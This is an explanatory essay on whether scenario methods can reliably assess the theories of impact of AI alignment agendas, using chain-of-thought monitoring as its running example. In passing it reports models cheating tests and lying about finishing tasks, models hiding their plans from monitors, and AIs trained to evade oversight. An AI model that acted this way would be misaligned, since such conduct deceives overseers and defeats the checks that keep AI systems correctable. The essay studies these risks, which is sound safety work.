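# Can scenario methods reliably assess an alignment agenda's theory of impact?

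## What would it mean to assess an alignment agenda's theory of impact reliably?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. An alignment agenda is a sustained, loosely organised programme of this research, such as trying to read the computations inside a model or using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Its theory of impact is the chain of steps by which the work would lead to less harm from AI. Many writers call this a "theory of change" instead. Neuromatch's *Theory of Change*, a guide for research teams, describes a pathway from research activities to outputs, then to outcomes, and finally to a clinical, social or policy benefit.

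Chain-of-thought monitoring is a convenient example. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers on this agenda study whether someone who reads that text can catch a model planning something its users would not want. Its theory of impact, written out in steps, runs roughly like this:

1. Research result: researchers build a monitor, often a second AI model, that reads the written reasoning and flags plans to deceive or sabotage.
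2. Adoption: a company that develops AI runs the monitor on its own systems, and keeps running it when doing so costs money or delays a product.
3. Changed behaviour: the company's systems carry out fewer harmful actions, because staff block the ones that the monitor flags.
4. Harm avoided: some accident or act of sabotage that would otherwise have happened does not happen.

The chain can fail at any step. A monitor may work in the laboratory, but companies may be unwilling to pay for it. A company may adopt it just as its models stop writing down the part of their reasoning that matters. Or the monitor may work as planned, but ordinary testing would have caught the same misbehaviour, so the agenda has prevented no harm.

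### How researchers state their theories of impact

Arb Research surveys the field every year. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts around 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts, into about 70 agendas, and most entries include a line headed "Theory of change". The team deliberately defines an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The agendas range from the tightly organised circuits research at the AI company Anthropic to "iterative alignment", which involves tuning existing models and has no leader. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment full-time.

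The theories vary considerably in form. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives a chain of steps: find techniques for supervising superior models that beat training on human ratings, track whether those techniques fail as capabilities grow, and so keep the stronger systems aligned. The chain has no step in which a developer adopts anything. The entry for iterative alignment consists almost entirely of assumptions, including that progress is smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. The entry for chain-of-thought monitoring is explicitly conditional on the written reasoning staying faithful to what the model is actually computing. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), also in the Shallow Review, makes one of the more modest claims, promising tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting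 hidden goals, which someone could at least begin to check now.

Arb Research also gives many agendas a "target case", meaning the range of alignment difficulty in which the agenda is supposed to help. It labels chain-of-thought monitoring "average". It labels agent foundations, which looks for a mathematical theory of agents and goals, "worst-case", meaning a world in which AI systems commonly seek power and deceive their supervisors from the start. Each label is a very small scenario, since it describes a kind of future in which the agenda would be valuable.

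The labels don't estimate whether an agenda will succeed. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matches agendas to the problems they would affect if they worked. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the difficulty of building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown. These matches are the reviewers' best guesses. The team spent about two hours on each entry and describes itself as non-specialist in almost all of them, although it asked ten people to read the whole draft and some fifty researchers to look over their own areas. The review is therefore a good catalogue of theories of impact, but it does not assess them.

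### Why nobody can test the chain directly

Governments have a standard idea of what it means to assess a programme's impact. According to the UK government's central evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book* (2026), an impact evaluation tests what changed, how large the change was and how far the programme caused it. An earlier edition, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, describes one way to establish causation, which is to allocate the programme at random and compare the people who received it with people who did not.

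These evaluation methods have almost no evidence to work with when applied to an alignment agenda. The harm is in the future and may come from systems that nobody has built. Such systems will arrive only once, so there is no series of cases from which to estimate a success rate. There is also no comparison case in which the same researchers spent the decade on something else. Waiting does not fully solve the problem, because if no catastrophe comes, the agenda may have prevented one or there may never have been one to prevent.

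The earlier links are easier to assess, because anyone with access can find out whether developers have adopted a technique, and researchers can measure how present models behave. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. A method that lowered such rates would have changed a real system's behaviour, and an assessor should count that in its favour.

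The hard part is inferring from there how a much more capable system would behave. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and then watch whether it does. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on models with deliberately built-in flaws, and must judge how far a good result on the proxy is evidence about what they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They put deciding which research directions are worth pursuing in the same class, and that is very nearly the task of assessing a theory of impact. Later experiments usually correct bad judgements of this sort in physics, but in alignment the correction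 might come only after a developer has deployed a misaligned system. The paper is mainly about research done by AI agents, but this part of the argument applies to human researchers too.

### Scenarios, and where the methods come from

People who still have to choose between agendas often fall back on imagining how things might go. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible course of events, written to inform a decision. This is close to the definition in the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which reviews 52 critical studies of scenario work. But there is little agreement on how to use the term. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about this to a 1991 remark that few techniques in futures studies have caused as much confusion.

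"There is a 70% chance that the most capable public model at the end of 2028 will write reasoning that people can read" is a forecast, which someone can score when the date comes. A scenario on the same subject might describe developers switching to models that reason in long strings of numbers, because this is cheaper, and leaving monitoring teams with nothing to read. It gives no probability and makes no prediction. If it is useful, it is because it shows that the agenda depends on a design decision that developers may make for reasons of cost. A scenario argument goes further and concludes that the agenda is therefore worth more, or less. Such arguments come in several forms, and their logic needs separate treatment.

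Scenario methods are older than alignment research. SRI, a research institute that helped formalise the technique for business and government, notes in *Scenario planning* that most accounts credit its origins to Herman Kahn, a Cold War futurist at the RAND Corporation. According to the European Environment Agency, RAND researchers in the late 1950s used scenarios to define the conditions under which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts later work into three schools. The best known grew out of RAND and became associated with the oil company Shell. Its usual procedure, the scenario-axes method, is to list the forces driving events, pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, cross them to make a matrix, and write a story for each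 box. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits this matrix to Pierre Wack in the 1970s and says most practitioners do not know it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. Gaston Berger and Michel Godet developed a separate French school, *La Prospective*. Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, also at RAND, began a third, which attached probabilities to trends and to the events that might change them. This history may be incomplete, because *Scenario Thinking* (MacKay and McKiernan, 2018) reports archival evidence of early British work in public policy that many accounts overlook.

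RAND originally used scenarios to assess weapons systems, which is much like using them to assess alignment agendas. In both cases, nobody can try out the option in the war, or the future, it is meant for.

### Four things "reliable" could mean

Someone who calls a scenario method reliable may be claiming any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Repeatability is the degree to which independent teams using the same method reach the same verdict. It is the easiest property to check because it requires no knowledge of the future. Several teams could separately assess the same ten agendas and compare results, or a second team could assign target cases to Arb Research's 70 agendas without seeing the published labels. One past project suggests that agreement may be low. The European Environment Agency describes a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute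 for Spatial Research in which observers found three different and contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes. The project went ahead anyway and produced several publications that treated the axes in different ways. If colleagues on one project cannot agree on what their axes mean, separate teams will probably not agree more.

Validity is the degree to which a method's verdicts match the real value of what it judges. Disagreement between teams is evidence against validity, since two opposite verdicts cannot both be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence for it, because the teams may share an error. In 1999 a US commission on national security examined 20 scenario studies in its field. According to the European Environment Agency's summary, all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns, and they rarely considered anything startling. A planner who had checked one of those studies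 against the other nineteen would have been reassured by their agreement. As an example of an error shared across a whole science, Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. They widely accepted it without supporting evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up.

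Agreement between teams is much weaker evidence when their errors are shared. Suppose that an agenda has a 50% chance of being worth funding, that any one team reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, and that five teams all say yes. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that the agenda is worth funding are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If all five verdicts depend entirely on the same assumption, taken from the same widely read scenario, they count as one verdict and the probability is still 70%. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the mistakes are independent. Bowkis and colleagues treat combining correlated evidence as one of the central unsolved problems in judging whether an AI system is safe. The problem also matters for judging alignment agendas, because the field is small and people in it read the same posts.

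Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated assessor calls 70% likely should come true. Most scenario work can't be judged on calibration because it doesn't give probabilities. Even well-calibrated probabilities may not help a funder choose between agendas. If an assessor gives each of 70 agendas a 10% chance of success and seven succeed, the assessor is perfectly calibrated, but the funder has learned nothing about which seven to support. An assessor can also rank the agendas correctly but be poorly calibrated, for example by stating every probability at twice its proper size.

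The remaining sense of reliability is whether people who use the method make better decisions than they would have made without it, which is presumably what a funder or a young researcher cares about. Checking this requires comparing users with non-users, and such comparisons are scarce. The European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make about the benefits of scenarios. Valid verdicts also don't automatically lead to better decisions. One study in that review reports that managers may reject a scenario when it identifies a threat to which they have no workable response, and an accurate account of why every current agenda fails could be rejected for the same reason. A wrong verdict can also lead to a good decision. A team might use a scenario to argue, mistakenly, that monitoring is worthless, and a funder who sits through the discussion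 might notice that four of its grants depend on the goodwill of a single company, and do something about it.

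## How are scenarios used to argue for or against an agenda?

Scenario arguments differ in what the writer assumes. A writer may assume that the research succeeds and ask which dangers remain, or assume that everyone adopts a method and look for a way it could still fail. These arguments support different conclusions, so a reader needs to know which kind an argument is before judging it.

### Best cases and failure stories

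In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed questions whose answers would help funders spend money well. One was which lines of alignment research are clear enough for newcomers to join and also aim at the hardest parts of the problem.

The appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, gives a procedure for assessing established research tracks. For each track, the assessor imagines what the experiments would show in the best case, and how confident anyone should then feel about deploying an AGI whose alignment depended mainly on that track. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do a very wide range of tasks.) The assessor then lists background facts, such as how AI systems generalise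 from their training, that would determine whether this success led to a good or bad outcome. Karnofsky hoped to learn which tracks would be most valuable if they went well, and which realistic failures no track addressed. Finally, the assessor works back from each best case to earlier observations and assigns them probabilities.

A best-case scenario can set an upper limit on what an agenda could achieve. For example, even a chain-of-thought monitor that never misreads a sentence can't catch a plan that the model doesn't write down. Identifying that limit doesn't require knowing whether researchers will ever build such a monitor. But the best case doesn't show how likely the agenda is to get near the limit, so a funder who ranked agendas by their best cases would favour the ambitious ones over the ones that probably work.

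In 2022 Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people who worked, even part-time, on what he called "comparative alignment", arguing explicitly that some agendas are worth more than others. That May, Evan Murphy published seven scenarios addressing this question for one agenda, interpretability research. Arb Research's catalogue covers many more agendas but does not rank them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work, is dissatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down". Its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a well-known example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, which a thief could fool by putting a picture in front of it. They want a second program, a "reporter", to tell them what the AI knows about the diamond. An obvious proposal is to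 train the reporter on cases where people can check the answer. But the reporter could learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe, which is right in every training case and wrong when a thief fools the camera. Because this story is plausible, ARC can reject the proposal without running an experiment.

Working this way lets ARC get through many ideas quickly, but ARC acknowledges that it may miss strategies that would work because real models have some helpful structure that the story ignores. A failure story can refute a claim that a method is safe in every case, but it can't show that the method would fail in the systems companies actually build. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring fails ARC's test because training might teach a model to leave its plans out of the text. But Arb Research lists monitoring as an agenda for average conditions, so supporters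 of monitoring could accept the story and continue their work. ARC went on to work on formal explanations of what neural networks compute, partly to recognise when an unfamiliar input may make a model behave strangely.

### Motivating scenarios and stated assumptions

Andrew Critch and David Krueger used scenarios more gently in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They examined 29 existing research directions and gave each a motivating scenario, examples of work to build on, and a description of possible harmful side effects. One danger they describe is that developers deploy a system without recognising that humanity could no longer stop it. Research on transparency might let the developers notice this in time.

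A motivating scenario shows at least one way the research could matter. This is useful, particularly to a researcher who has never thought about extreme risks, but such scenarios are easy to write. A reasonably inventive writer could probably attach a story of harm to most branches of computer science. The accompanying accounts of side effects offer some protection, since the writer has to consider how the same research could do damage. Later in 2020 Critch published a list that made research areas easier to compare than the 29 separate stories had, by giving each area numerical scores for how much it would help, how much people would learn from it and how neglected it was.

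A company can also start from its beliefs about the future and derive the agenda from them. In April 2025 Google DeepMind did this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It states five assumptions:

- Developers will build the most capable systems by roughly the present methods, so the company concentrates on safeguards that fit those methods.
- AI ability will not stop at the human level. Supervisors will therefore need AI help to judge work that they could not judge alone.
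- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, and 2030 is plausible, which favours safeguards that a developer could put in place at short notice.
- AI may speed up AI research, leaving less time for each new problem.
- Abilities will grow without large jumps relative to the computing power and effort that go in, so researchers can test safeguards on today's models and adjust as they go.

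At most, this argument shows that the priorities make sense if the beliefs are true. Stating the beliefs lets a critic see which priorities depend on each one. Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI ability, for example, would object to the last assumption and to the plan to learn by testing, but may have no objection to AI-assisted supervision. Stating a belief doesn't make it more likely to be true, though, and a company may find it easiest to believe in a future that suits the research it already does.

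### Comparing strategies across several futures

In a 2024 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke argued that forecasts about AI are a poor guide because experts disagree widely and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Katzke therefore recommended considering several futures together. The assessor chooses a few "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine what strategies make sense, such as how soon AGI arrives or how hard alignment is. Each parameter takes a few values, each combination of values is a scenario, and the assessor judges every strategy in every scenario.

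Anthropic has argued for its agenda using scenarios that differ in one parameter, the difficulty of making AI safe. Its research aims to develop better techniques for making systems safe and better tests of how safe they are. If the problem is easy, the techniques work and the tests confirm it. If it is very hard, the failure of the techniques is a warning, and the tests help convince other people of the danger. The combination is therefore useful at every level of difficulty. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's agenda is better than another at any of those levels.

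Adding a second parameter can change an assessor's conclusion about the first. Katzke combines Anthropic's three levels of alignment difficulty with three possible dates for AGI, which makes nine scenarios. A later date may look better when considered alone, but if alignment is easy, AGI might do so much good that an earlier date would be better.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of scenarios, and Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through them all at around four to six parameters. One study of European competition law had five parameters and 486 combinations, and mostly judged the parameters separately instead. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts for forecasts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. This makes the task manageable, but it brings back the expert forecasts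 that Katzke was trying to avoid.

The assessor also needs a standard of success within each scenario. Katzke suggests using "theories of victory", or accounts of how people avoid catastrophe, and says they should be sustainable. If a strategy held the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the total risk over a century would still be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agenda that only keeps the annual risk steady therefore gives people more time to find another way to lower it.

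Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a project that Katzke also discusses, connected 26 parameters in a diagram, each with its own smaller model, to show how they jointly affect the chance of catastrophe. In 2021 the project's members tried to add alignment agendas, and were able to model iterated distillation and amplification most fully. This agenda involves repeatedly training a model to match the work of a person assisted by copies of an earlier model. In the diagram, it succeeded only if the research finished before highly capable AI arrived, the resulting systems could compete with less careful ones, and any system that did best on the training objective would also have the intended aims.

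Other agendas were harder to fit in. Work on transparency supports several alignment methods, but the diagram gave each agenda a largely separate path. The project's members also could not decide how to value partial success, such as an agenda that misses its target but produces a tool that another group needs. They blamed their unfinished model and the lack of a clear theory of impact behind many agendas. Katzke considers the approach fragile, since a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture anything so complicated and unprecedented. The attempt still gave researchers a useful list of what they had failed to specify, including what success would look like, how long the work would take and what kind of AI they were assuming.

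People have continued to compare plans across futures. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted safety plans by how much political and institutional support they would need, and estimated the risk of AI takeover under each, from 7% with the most support to 75% with almost none. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on the plans for low to middling support, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The safest plan was a lower priority because the support it needs may never come. UK government departments have also used the method, stress-testing their policies against scenarios first developed in 2023, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*.

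A comparison of this kind can show which strategies do well in which of the listed futures and whether any strategy does tolerably in all of them, but its value depends on how well the futures were chosen.

### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) describes the most demanding use of a single scenario, which is to test a proposal by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote AI 2027, a widely read forecast in the form of a story. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, and that the places where the writer gets stuck show what needs repair. It distinguishes scenario scrutiny, which tests and strengthens one plan, from scenario planning, which explores a range of possible futures.

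The writer moves forward event by event, repeatedly asking "What happens next?" and "Is the world in equilibrium?" Asking the first question keeps the writer from jumping from a good intention to a good result. The world is in equilibrium if every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a company in the story is ignoring an obvious advantage, the writer should explain why or change the story.

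The group expects the exercise to expose several kinds of flaw. Some proposals contain little except an appeal to good values. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they have no idea who would do what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining programmes look sensible because workers displaced by earlier technologies found new kinds of job, but a writer who describes an AI that can do all knowledge work has to decide what people should retrain for and how soon AI will do that too. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what happens after the race is won. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead.

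The equilibrium question is meant to catch hidden optimism about how other people will behave. A writer may describe an international safety agreement and forget that the countries would otherwise be racing, and so have reasons to look for a way out of it. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, and cited US tariffs and export controls. The group allows for irrational behaviour, as long as the writer gives the reason for it. But two writers who disagree about how a president behaves will then reach different equilibria, and possibly different verdicts on the same proposal.

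The group's best example of the method working comes from drafting its own scenario. It wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of this technology did not exist at that point in the story. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and also changed its actual policy priorities. The example is convincing because the mistake was about timing, and a list of recommendations can include both a treaty and the means of verifying it without anyone noticing that work on verification must start years earlier. It is still a single case, reported by the people who recommend the method, and a good reviewer might have caught the same problem in an ordinary policy paper.

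A proposal can also be coherent but miss the main danger. The group tests laws that make AI developers liable for harm in the AI 2027 scenario, where a US company has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues and loses the race if it stops, and liability law doesn't seem to affect either outcome. A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, or that it is one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies and says that its method suits "grand plan" proposals best.

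For more modest proposals, it offers a separate test. The writer works out a main scenario and adds the proposal to it. The ending can stay the same, because the proposal was only supposed to help a little. The writer then looks for a scenario in which the proposal matters, and asks how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the main one to get there.

Suppose that in an assessor's main scenario, developers move to models whose reasoning nobody can read, so chain-of-thought monitoring achieves nothing. For monitoring to matter, the assessor has to change three things. The reasoning must stay readable, which the assessor gives a 40% chance. Given that, a developer must keep the monitor running even when this is expensive, which gets 50%. Given both, the monitor must catch a disastrous act that other safeguards would have missed, which gets 20%. Multiplying these gives a 4%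 chance that monitoring prevents a disaster. That could easily justify a research programme, so the test gives a funder a number to weigh against the cost.

The probability of the futures in which an agenda helps is a better guide to its value than how much the main scenario must be changed for it to help. Every detailed scenario is unlikely. If the main one has a 5% chance of being roughly right, an agenda that helps only in very different futures may still be worth pursuing.

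The essay is about policy and does not discuss a difficulty that arises when scenario scrutiny is applied to research. A writer can reason about how companies would respond to a new law, but asking "what happens next?" cannot settle whether researchers can learn to read an AI's goals, so the writer has to assume that they do. Scenario scrutiny therefore tests the later steps in an alignment agenda's theory of impact, such as adoption, but other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether the research will succeed.

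Those later steps can fail. For example, a monitor might flag signs of sabotage three weeks before a product launch. The company could cancel the launch, but a competitor is close behind, so the company's incentives favour retraining the model until the warnings stop. This may teach the model to conceal its plans instead of giving them up. To give this scenario a better ending, a supporter of monitoring would have to add something, perhaps a rule against training models on the monitor's warnings, and that addition would improve the agenda.

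The group thinks every proposal should pass the test, but that passing isn't enough to make a proposal good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with a bid, which don't win the contract but let the client reject unrealistic bids early. The requirement is probably fairer to policies than to research. If nobody can write a success story for a research agenda, the agenda may be hopeless, or it may have a use nobody has thought of yet. The lack of a story should count most against an agenda whose supporters claim to know exactly how it will help.

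The essay also describes the drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario follows one path and doesn't show which events the writer considers likely, so readers can waste effort arguing over unimportant details. It also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused, or become too attached to one story, so the group recommends writing many scenarios and choosing policies that would work in a good number of them.

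### What AI 2040 assumes

The AI Futures Project published the scenario it had been drafting on 9 July 2026, with six authors, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, confirmed in an August interview with Lawfare that the scenario is an application of scenario scrutiny, and said that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

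In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country follows its incentives, even when that means trying to thwart America. The scenario therefore tests the incentives of every government except the one that has to adopt the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test can't take for granted the political change on which the policy depends. He is right about adoption, but it is reasonable to assume adoption when asking whether the plan would work once a government had chosen it. The authors estimate the chance of that choice separately, at 5–20% according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Assuming adoption would be more damaging for an alignment agenda, because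 companies not adopting it is one of the most likely ways for its theory of impact to fail.

Algorism notes the postscript's request that critics judge the plan against real alternatives. Alexander calls the plan a floor, and suggests asking where any rival proposal would lead and whether that outcome is as good.

Readers found weaknesses that a year of drafting had not removed. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the US and China reach their deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks it would be more plausible, and a better strategy, for the US to regulate its own companies first, and that he changed his mind mostly because of feedback. Another reader, commenting on the announcement, raised the equilibrium question by asking why the government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they would be by the 2028 election. Publishing a scenario gives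 critics something definite to attack, which may be as useful as anything the writers learn while drafting it.

In AI 2040, alignment researchers work under far better conditions than they do now. As Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, several AIs from different companies monitor each AI as it works. Other teams train AIs to evade the monitoring, and fix the system whenever one succeeds. Researchers then use interpretability and better training to produce AIs that match top human experts and behave honestly, although nobody can prove they would do so in every situation. Governments halt progress at that level in the mid-2030s. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, possibly thinking a hundred times faster than people. They try to design systems whose good behaviour can be proved, and by 2040 they have solved the problem.

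Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could manage this alone in ten years. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers could plausibly do it within a few years, but concedes that there may be no robust solution. In that case, governments could extend the pause under the plan. This is sensible policy, but it makes the scenario a weak test of whether any particular agenda would succeed, because slow research only delays the happy ending.

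The danger is then that the treaty fails before the research is finished. Friedman reports that the group itself estimates about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, the agreement would have a 72% chance of surviving intact for five years and a 27% chance for twenty. So even in this favourable future, an agenda that delivers quickly is worth considerably more than an equally good one that takes two decades.

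A technical roadmap that accompanies AI 2040 covers a much less favourable future. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that a responsible company is in the lead, that its managers will accept very costly delays for safety, and that competitors are one to twelve months behind. The roadmap is presented as "a very rough draft". Research that needs ten years under a stable treaty would be of little use to that company, but a monitor that already works fairly well might help.

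## What follows about an agenda's value from a set of scenarios?

A funder choosing between a slow research programme and a monitor that already works needs to know how likely each scenario is and how much each agenda would change in it. The standard way to combine the two is to multiply them for each scenario and add up the results:

V = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

An agenda's expected value, V, is the sum of p × d across all scenarios, where p is a scenario's probability and d is the difference the agenda makes in it. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. If the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, d is the risk without the agenda minus the risk with it, in percentage points. The risk without the agenda must account for what other people would do instead. If another laboratory would have published the same technique a year later, d includes only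 the effect of having it a year earlier.

### The terms that scenario arguments leave out

Most scenario arguments supply only part of this sum.

| Kind of argument | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | An upper limit on d if the research succeeds | The chance of success, and what would have happened anyway |
| Failure story | One scenario in which d is zero or worse | The probability of that scenario, and d in all the others |
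| Motivating scenario | One scenario in which d is above zero | Its probability, and the size of d |
| Stated assumptions | The futures in which a set of priorities makes sense | The probability that the assumptions hold |
| Comparison across futures | A rough d for each listed scenario | Usually the probabilities, and always the futures nobody listed |
| Scenario scrutiny | A believable path to a d above zero | The probability of that path, and d on other paths |

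The smaller test that accompanies scenario scrutiny comes closest to the full sum. Its 4% estimate for chain-of-thought monitoring combines the probability of a suitable future with the chance that monitoring matters in that future, but it omits futures in which monitoring does harm.

Forecasts usually give the probability of an event, such as 20%, but not how much a particular action would change it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests this is one reason officials make so little use of forecasts. The report recommends conditional questions instead. For an alignment agenda, that would mean asking the same forecaster for the risk of catastrophe if the agenda gets its funding and the risk if it doesn't.

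The difference, d, is usually the harder number to find. The AI Futures Project has estimated it for one policy. In its worked example, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it lowers that to about 40%. So d is about 35 points, but both figures are judgements, and *Agreements Have a Clock* uses them only as illustrative inputs.

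The position is worse for research because, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 0.12 over a year gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The paper also distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given ability from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A monitor on deployed systems mainly reduces the first, so its d depends on which danger is larger.

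The size of d depends heavily on how dangerous the scenario was to begin with. Suppose a technique halves the hazard everywhere. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then becomes the square root of what it was. If the risk was 75%, it falls to 50%, a gain of 25 points. If it was 99%, it falls only to 90%, and if it was 11%, it falls to just under 6%. The technique is therefore worth most in futures of middling danger, and an agenda doesn't necessarily become more valuable when its supporters describe a more dangerous one.

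### An invented example

Suppose a funder can support agenda A or agenda B, at the same cost, and has three scenarios. In the first, AI improves gradually. In the second, one company automates its own research and progress suddenly speeds up. In the third, the catastrophe comes before anyone can use the results of either agenda. The last two rows of the table show how much each agenda reduces the risk, in percentage points.

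| | 1. Gradual progress | 2. Sudden speed-up | 3. Too late | Futures nobody wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Agenda A | 1 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| Agenda B | 2 | 1 | 0 | ? |

Counting only the written scenarios, A scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.6 points and B scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. A is ahead, but three-quarters of its score comes from the second scenario.

The choice between A and B depends on that scenario's probability, q. If the probabilities of the first two scenarios still sum to 0.7, A scores 0.7 + 3q and B scores 1.4 − q, so A is better when q is above 0.175 and B is better when it is below. Two funders who put the sudden speed-up at 0.2 and 0.6 disagree a great deal about the future, yet both should choose A. A third who puts it at 0.15 should choose B, even if all three accept every detail of the stories. People also tend to give vividly described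 futures too much probability, so a well-written second scenario could lead the third funder to choose A instead.

The scores above assume that neither agenda has any effect in futures that the scenarios don't describe. But alignment research can do harm, for example by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. The undescribed futures have a one-in-ten chance of occurring. If A raises the risk by 5 points in them and B has no effect, A loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, which cancels its lead and leaves both agendas at 1.1.

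A funder who can afford both agendas can't just add 1.6 and 1.1. If either A or B alone would prevent a catastrophe, the second agenda adds nothing in that case. The d for each agenda should be the difference it makes on top of work already going ahead.

### Multiplying the steps of a theory of impact

Each d depends on a chain of steps, and the agenda needs all of them. Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a similar structure called an event tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as a possible tool for AI. The analyst starts from an event that could lead to an accident, draws a branch wherever a safety system may work or fail, and gives each branch a probability.

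If a theory of impact has five steps and each has a 0.8 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Small errors in the estimate for each step change this result substantially. At 0.9 per step it is 0.59, and at 0.7 it is 0.17.

Funding several agendas helps, but less if they depend on the same thing. The chance that at least one of three independent chains of this kind succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or 0.70. If all three share one step, such as companies being willing to pay for safety, the chance is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³], or 0.64. Adding more chains that share this step can never raise the chance above 0.8.

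The loss is larger when the shared step is less likely to succeed. If the companies have a 0.4 probability of being willing to pay, instead of 0.8, three agendas that all rely on them have a 0.32 chance of at least one success, while three that each rely on a separate and equally doubtful decision have a 0.42 chance. A funder who supports a varied list of techniques may therefore be much less diversified than it seems.

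Some people distrust this kind of multiplication. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

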